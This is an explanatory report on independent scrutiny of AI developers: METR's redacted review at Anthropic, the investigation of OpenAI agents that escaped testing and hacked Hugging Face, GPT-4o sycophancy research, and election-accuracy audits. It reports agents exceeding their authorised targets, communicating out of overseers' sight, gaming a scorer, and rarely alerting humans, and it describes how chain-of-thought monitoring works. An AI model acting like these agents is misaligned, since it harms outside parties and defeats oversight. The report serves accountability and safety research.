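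| Work under the terms announced in October | Access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No veto; could redact only agreed categories | Not yet known |

The November assessment evidently didn't have the full protection of the October terms, since Anthropic could redact anything non-public. This may be because METR had started work two months before the announcement. Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier reviews, but the table shows that METR had also seen much less that the company would want to remove, so a review without redactions isn't necessarily a sign of openness.

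Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the working conditions better than the legal position, because a bank can't normally choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

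### What the redactions removed

METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they protected. Mowshowitz notes that they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. This is a serious loss because forecasts of what happens next depend heavily on those bottlenecks.

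Anthropic said it redacted confidential information to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, and also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to specify by how much.

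METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It was concerned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders cannot check whether they would.

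In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the general argument for publishing such evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she objects that "verifying" and "auditing" presuppose clear claims and settled methods, which research on losing control of AI doesn't yet have. An accountant can check a company's books privately because accountants have agreed on what the books should contain. Evaluators of AI risk are still working out the equivalent, and they can't easily learn from one another's judgements if the evidence is secret.

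Anthropic could compromise by disclosing the material confidentially to more people. On 27 November the UK House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote for the company that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne's argument is stronger in principle, since Anthropic's stated worry is about other developers. Anthropic's letter didn't explain why a committee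 couldn't keep the material secret, though every additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

### The threshold statement and the training delay

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold.

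The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had measured that rate of progress, so its work may have contributed. But METR had also suggested that models from July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, which Anthropic did not concede. Anthropic had another reason to make a statement at that time. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was about to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has to tell investors about important risks.

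On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

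Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, nearly eight weeks before METR published, so METR should not be credited with the delay. METR was already working inside Anthropic by then, and its staff may have influenced the company's thinking in conversation, but neither side has said so. In the letter to the committee, White called METR's findings serious and described the company's recent steps as voluntary moves towards the principles in Amodei's essay. White attributed the September call to accelerating progress across the industry, and did not attribute the call or the later steps to METR.

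## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report, and on 29 July, two weeks before METR's staff started work at Anthropic, it agreed to let outsiders investigate how the models had behaved.

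An incident investigation examines behaviour that has already had real consequences, so investigators don't have to ask, as they would after a designed test, whether the model would act the same way outside a simulation. But they can't choose the conditions, and they depend on the company for the records.

### Six days on the premises

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and read transcripts on site, including the agents' chains of thought. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

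OpenAI set the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators couldn't query the internal research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. They could read the model's reasoning, but they couldn't test an explanation of its behavior by changing the conditions and running it again.

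OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. The private version had more than 100 quotations from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty, so the published version paraphrases some of the others. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the senders among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could find the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly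 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely sender. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have had to judge the incident from less than a third of the activity, selected by OpenAI.

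### Logs too long for people to read

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than thirty working years. AI models could in principle process that much text in under four minutes at the 400 million tokens a minute OpenAI allowed on the last visit.

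The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, sort them and pick out passages for people to check. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. In one early draft, the AI readers missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another AI reader reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

METR also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol was credulous and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of one plainly malicious and deceptive act didn't make the deception clear. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the act.

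GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case in which it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The investigators could check the number of messages against the records, but they relied much more on the AI readers' judgement for why the agents acted as they did. METR worried that the readers might have made the agents seem less deceptive, more impressive and better coordinated than they were, so its findings may understate the deception and overstate the teamwork.

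### What each report added

METR and OpenAI both published reports on the hack on 26 August. METR's is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and hadn't agreed to check its claims, so neither report verifies the other.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible.

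The outside investigators also described the agents' motive differently from OpenAI. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking problems, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the attack couldn't have helped them.

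METR's evidence on motive is suggestive but rough. An AI reader classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's shorter post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly agrees with METR, saying that many agents kept going because of the scorer after they had the right answer. The distinction matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed the agents' interest in the scorer.

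METR also found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Yet a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. So telling the models more clearly what was allowed might not have been enough.

OpenAI's report covered events before and after the period METR examined, including warnings OpenAI missed. One of the company's teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these failures.

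OpenAI could also examine how it had trained the models. In some training tasks, agents had earned rewards by cheating, which reinforced the behaviour. Impossible tasks made this worse. ExploitGym had 898 problems, including 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

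Neither report printed the agents' instructions, and Forlini criticises OpenAI for this omission. METR did describe them, saying that each agent was told to attack its target only through one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

### What the investigators had agreed not to ask

An obvious criticism of this arrangement is that it excluded the most important events. The investigators had agreed not to cover the agents' unauthorised communication, which began in May, or their later compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. They had also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies. OpenAI's report says that agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, in work OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack, but the investigators couldn't examine that judgement.

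The investigators also had to leave out how the behaviour arose in training. Shortly before the investigation, METR had called for independent inquiries into serious incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR considered this one of the central questions. It may also be the most useful question for a developer trying to prevent a repeat.

In OpenAI's defence, it had no duty to let in outside investigators. It could have published only its own account, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete. OpenAI also explained its dates, saying that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July.

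This is a good reason for METR to have accepted the terms, but the missing questions are no less important. The voluntary arrangement also affected the report. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The proposed standing access would make investigators less dependent on an invitation after each incident.

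### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of GPT-6 Astra's, to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI also tightened its alignment requirements throughout development, including for experimental models it never intends to release. New training rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for how serious misbehaviour must be before staff intervene in a training run.

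OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had such monitors before July but hadn't run them on the ExploitGym tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

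OpenAI bases this programme on its own inquiry, which included reviewing the reasoning and actions in millions of earlier model runs. It credits CrowdStrike, a security company it brought in as an adviser, with validating key findings and helping to identify improvements. OpenAI says METR and Redwood's work "informed its own analysis", but doesn't attribute any specific change to either group. It gives the Astra model's growing abilities as a separate reason for tightening safeguards.

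The outside investigators may have had more influence than this shows. They sent OpenAI drafts on 1, 7 and 19 August, and some of the new training fits their findings about impossible tasks and agents that followed one another's requests. But OpenAI had the same transcripts and many more, so it could have reached those conclusions alone. The investigators probably did not influence the quarantine, since the model was already unavailable to them during their work. Their clearest effect was on the investigation itself, because their check for missing activity led OpenAI to assemble a much fuller set of transcripts.

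### A test built from the incident

OpenAI also based a test on the incident, and this exercise with planted targets, described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, uses some of ExploitGym's hardest problems. When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The system card's figure of 55.4% for Sol is for maximum reasoning effort. At that setting, Astra legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed without resorting to the planted target.

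The 48% doesn't measure how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments on attacks outside the assigned task, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could cut the rate to less than 1% of its original level. If the same reduction applied to this test, the 48% would fall to less than 0.5%.

OpenAI based two further measurements on its own report on the incident. The first used problems similar to those in the hack, and Sol speculated about finding other agents in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. The second gave models a browsing task in which they could reach a simulated message board containing improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra still engaged with the board in 27%.

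Such results didn't reassure Greenblatt, who said in a comment quoted by Transformer that a fall from a high rate to nearly zero suggested "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI was fixing particular behaviours without removing the drives behind them. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target the planted-target test or reproduce the incident, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training. But AISI found that Astra exceeded its limits in 12% of runs of another hacking exercise, which gives Greenblatt's objection some support.

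## Flattery in GPT-4o and the studies that followed

In April 2025, ChatGPT users discovered within days that an update to GPT-4o had made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had tested the update and released it anyway. Users found this serious fault using only their own conversations, whereas the investigators at OpenAI needed several visits and confidential transcripts to establish what the company's agents had done to Hugging Face.

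Some of the complaints were about absurd praise. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. ChatGPT also gave more dangerous replies. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

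### How the update got through

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattery. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin" but later welcomed the much fuller second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

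An example with invented numbers shows how training on users' ratings can favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Once users' ratings count for more than a third, training favours flattery, even though nobody chose it as a goal.

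OpenAI's results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version, but this was weaker evidence than it appeared, because A/B tests judge a model partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the sycophancy.

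OpenAI also has expert testers who talk to each model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, so their complaints clearly contributed to the withdrawal, though it doesn't say how much.

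Users therefore helped cause the fault and reveal it. When they click to rate a reply, they judge it alone, often at the moment when praise is most pleasant, whereas in a complaint they can describe a pattern and explain why it is harmful. But complaints arrive only after release, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Complaints are also more likely to expose ridiculous flattery than subtle flattery, because users may well notice the problem when a chatbot calls them divine but probably won't when it wrongly reassures them about a family quarrel.

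OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. These promises address the failures it had described, but outsiders can verify only some of them. They can read a sycophancy test if OpenAI publishes it, but they usually can't tell whether it held back an update because a tester felt uneasy.

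### Comparing chatbots with human advisers

The complaints couldn't show how common flattery was or how it affected people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They began testing models in March 2025, before the faulty update, and used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their results therefore concern the ordinary behaviour of chatbots, not the release that OpenAI withdrew. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the final version, published in *Science* under the same title.

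Earlier research had mostly tested whether models agree with false claims. Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what was right for you", it contradicts the user but still flatters them.

The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts and measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

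- In 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average rate was 48 points higher.
- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had blamed the poster every time. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- In 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

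The Decoder describes an example from the Reddit set in which a poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The human commenter with the top-voted reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. On general advice, that would mean the models endorsed about 87% of actions and humans 39%, so the models did so more than twice as often.

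The measure has weaknesses. For the first and third sets, it counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model left about 29% of the advice requests and 22% of the harmful statements. The human advisers were newspaper columnists and Reddit users with top-voted replies, who may be blunter than most people. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the unclear replies in other ways and when they used paid online workers to judge the Reddit posts. The direction of the gap is therefore well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

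### What flattering replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

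| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling right after an approving reply | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

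A warm tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that an AI had written the reply. A cooler style or an "AI-generated" label would therefore probably not protect people's judgement. After a disapproving reply, about 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% after an approving reply.

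Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the approving model more. In the live experiment, they also said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many described the approving model as objective or fair, and people who thought an adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

It is hard to tell how much flattery contributed to these results, because the researchers instructed the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and there was no neutral version. Part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic, and part of the preference from disliking a chatbot that condemned them. The researchers say they left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval.

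The live conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so participants who felt more right afterwards weren't necessarily mistaken. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement because the community had agreed who was at fault, but participants had no real relationship at stake. Because the experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, they show that a chatbot's verdict can sway people, but not how much months of ordinary flattery would damage a friendship.

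### The 2026 repeat with newer chatbots

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Klem and Peters repeated part of this work on newer models using *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test by Cheng and several of the same colleagues that also draws on the Reddit forum. *ELEPHANT* checks whether a model validates the user's feelings or behaviour, softens its criticism, accepts the user's account, or takes the user's side whichever party is asking. For the last of these, the researchers present the same conflict from each side and count the cases where the model tells both people they did nothing wrong.

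Most researchers test models through an API, a connection meant for programmers, because it makes it easy to run thousands of prompts. The public uses apps and websites, where companies add their own instructions and features. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 replies through both routes. The table shows the share of replies that were sycophantic, averaged over the four kinds.

| Model | Through the API | In the public chatbot |
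|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four public chatbots gave users more flattery than API tests would suggest. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because its API version took both sides in 82.3% of conflicts, compared with 43% for its public version. Klem and Peters couldn't determine which product features caused these differences. They suspect instructions that encourage warmth, and cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic.

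These percentages aren't rates of harmful flattery, because validating someone's feelings or criticising them gently can be good manners. Klem and Peters accept that the test may overcount sycophancy. The two-sided test depends less on manners, but an answer that neither person behaved badly could also be reasonable. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement about facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

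### What developers now test

The clearest effect on development came in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) discusses the GPT-4o episode and says that system prompts have less effect than further training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials on real conversations, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

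OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score, so the result on the fixed test is weak evidence of a general improvement. The figures from real use are better evidence, but they also come from OpenAI. An audit by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters summarise, provides some outside support. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with both models and rated the intensity of overt praise and sycophancy. In ChatGPT, the average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. ChatGPT-5.3's high score on the broader test suggests that OpenAI has had more success reducing conspicuous praise than subtler ways of taking the user's side, though the two studies used different measures and model versions.

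Developers also test conversations with distressed users, for whom uncritical agreement can be especially dangerous. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update, and that the update reduced inadequate replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also created new test sets for unhealthy emotional dependence and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It reported that its next fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on both than the October version.

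In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replaced tests of single replies with long simulated conversations in which the "user" adapts to what the model writes. It measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies, and found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests are closer to how a conversation can gradually go wrong, but OpenAI writes the policies, designs the simulated users and grades the results.

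Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, the version Klem and Peters tested. It also found that Sonnet 5 gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring these is useful because a developer could otherwise get a good sycophancy score by making its model needlessly harsh. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's results on user wellbeing are comparable with those of Opus 4.8.

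None of these results comes from Cheng and colleagues' tests, and neither company attributes its training changes to their work. It may still have influenced what developers chose to measure, but the documented link is between the GPT-4o withdrawal and GPT-5's training.

### Why approval is a poor guide

Removing the thumbs-up signal wouldn't solve the problem. Developers also train models on records of which of two replies people prefer, and ELEPHANT found that these preference datasets implicitly reward social sycophancy. Votes on public leaderboards can have a similar effect. In the live experiment, people liked and trusted the chatbot that left them less willing to apologise, so a company that optimises for satisfaction may make its product worse at giving advice while its ratings rise. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this and propose that regulators require sycophancy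 audits before release.

OpenAI has acted against this incentive at least once, by training GPT-5 to flatter less, and some users disliked the change. According to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), these users found GPT-5 "colder" and said they had "lost a friend". In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated the serious mental health risks, and OpenAI later offered more expressive personalities.

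Letting users choose a chatbot's personality need not bring back flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model's verdict swayed people but its friendliness didn't, so a warm chatbot could in principle still tell users that they were wrong. It would be hard to train one, though, if warmth and agreement tend to increase together. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better target than a click after each reply. But someone a chatbot has talked out of apologizing may stay satisfied for a long time, because they never hear the other person's side.

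## Chatbots, voters and persuasion

A chatbot could affect an election if it gives millions of voters the wrong deadline or slants what it tells them about a policy. Outside researchers audit chatbots for accuracy by asking them the questions voters ask and grading the replies. To learn whether chatbots change people's minds, researchers run randomised experiments, in which they assign people to different chatbots and compare their views afterwards.

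States United's *AI and Elections* cites a June 2026 survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. On Election Day that share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people in these conversations wanted information, such as how to register.

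### An audit of seven chatbots

Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Its founder reports the results up to October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The audit covered 63 close races for Congress and governor. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

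Using search phrases as test questions stops researchers from writing questions they expect chatbots to fail. But people often write to a chatbot in full sentences, describe their own circumstances and ask follow-up questions, so a search phrase is an imperfect substitute for a real conversation.

Asking the same question repeatedly matters because a chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next, and the web pages it reads also change. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports 151,872 answers collected on 85 of the 89 days from 24 July to 20 October, an average of about four answers a day for each product in each race.

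In a graded October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The nonprofit promised to publish its full methodology with the final report, after the election. Gardner and Chambers (2026) say in *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms* that skilled staff extensively checked the quality of the final set of 312,734 answers.

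Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming all seven contributed equally to the sample.

Error rates also need to be read alongside refusals, because a chatbot that declines more often may make fewer mistakes and still help fewer voters. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

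Some answers were false because the chatbots accurately copied false data. On 20 October, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good found the firm's numbers in 869 answers about 15 races. Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls. Copilot gave 298 of them, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13. A grader who checked the answers against their sources before the admission would probably have marked them correct.

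### Testing a model or testing a product

Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the audit used its developer interface, or API. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on Claude's web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. If a deadline changed after a model was trained, the new date won't be in its training data. In an earlier update on its election safeguards, Anthropic said that Claude can find current information when web search is enabled. Anthropic chooses the Claude app's tools and instructions, but a programmer using the API may leave search off. Two products that use the same model can also give different answers because they search different sites. Klem and Peters found similar differences when they measured flattery through the app and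 the API.

Anthropic had also tested whether Claude searched the web when it should, using more than 200 election questions in three versions each. Searching lets Claude give a current answer, but that answer can still be wrong, as the fabricated polls show.

Meta made a stronger version of the objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a Meta spokesperson who called an audit run through APIs "meaningless" because the public would use the Meta AI app rather than Llama 2, which is meant for developers. Meta said that when it put the same questions to the app, most replies directed people to official sources. This was a fair point about Meta's app, but the audit was not meaningless, because other companies build products on such models and their customers may get the answers it found.

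If half of Claude's graded answers came through the API, those answers would have had to be wrong about 57% of the time for the web product to have matched ChatGPT's error rate of 10%. That is conceivable if search was off. The nonprofit's web results count against the choice of interface as the explanation, although "comparable" is a loose description. Researchers could settle the matter by asking the same questions on the same day through both routes, recording whether search was on, and publishing a separate error rate for each route.

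### Whether anyone retested the fixes

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to Democracy Works for voting information. The nonpartisan nonprofit compiles its data with election officials and monitors changes. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that the group's data on registration, deadlines and polling places was available in ChatGPT. Anthropic announced a similar plan for Claude in mid-October, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

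The nonprofit published the audit's October findings on 26 October, after both announcements, so they can't have prompted either one. OpenAI had announced its partnership before the autumn and credits no outside audit. The October sample may mix answers from before and after the changes, which would make it a poor guide to how either product performed on Election Day.

The Washington Post came closest to an independent retest. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every American county. Among more than 3,000 guides, ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Schaul and Duncan found that the data partnerships hadn't prevented significant errors. But listing every candidate is harder than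 giving a registration deadline, so their results don't show whether wrong deadlines became rarer.

Other audits can't fill this gap either, because they used different questions. ISD, a research institute, gave each of six models 400 prompts and chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were disputed. That probably made its questions harder than popular search phrases, so a different error rate wouldn't show that a product had changed.

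Microsoft's claim about Copilot needs the same kind of before-and-after comparison. The nonprofit planned to keep collecting answers through Election Day, so it could make that comparison if Microsoft disclosed when it changed Copilot. Gardner and Chambers report extensive problems in the chatbots' answers but don't mention a retest of any fix.

### Persuasion by experts and by AI

An audit can find a false statement, but it can't measure whether an answer changed anyone's mind. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

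These are demanding comparisons. Some earlier studies, summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), found AI-written political messages about as persuasive as messages by ordinary people. Donations are also better evidence of persuasion than survey answers, because they cost the participant money. But the ratio "three times as effective" doesn't show how much either side raised or how long any change of mind lasted.

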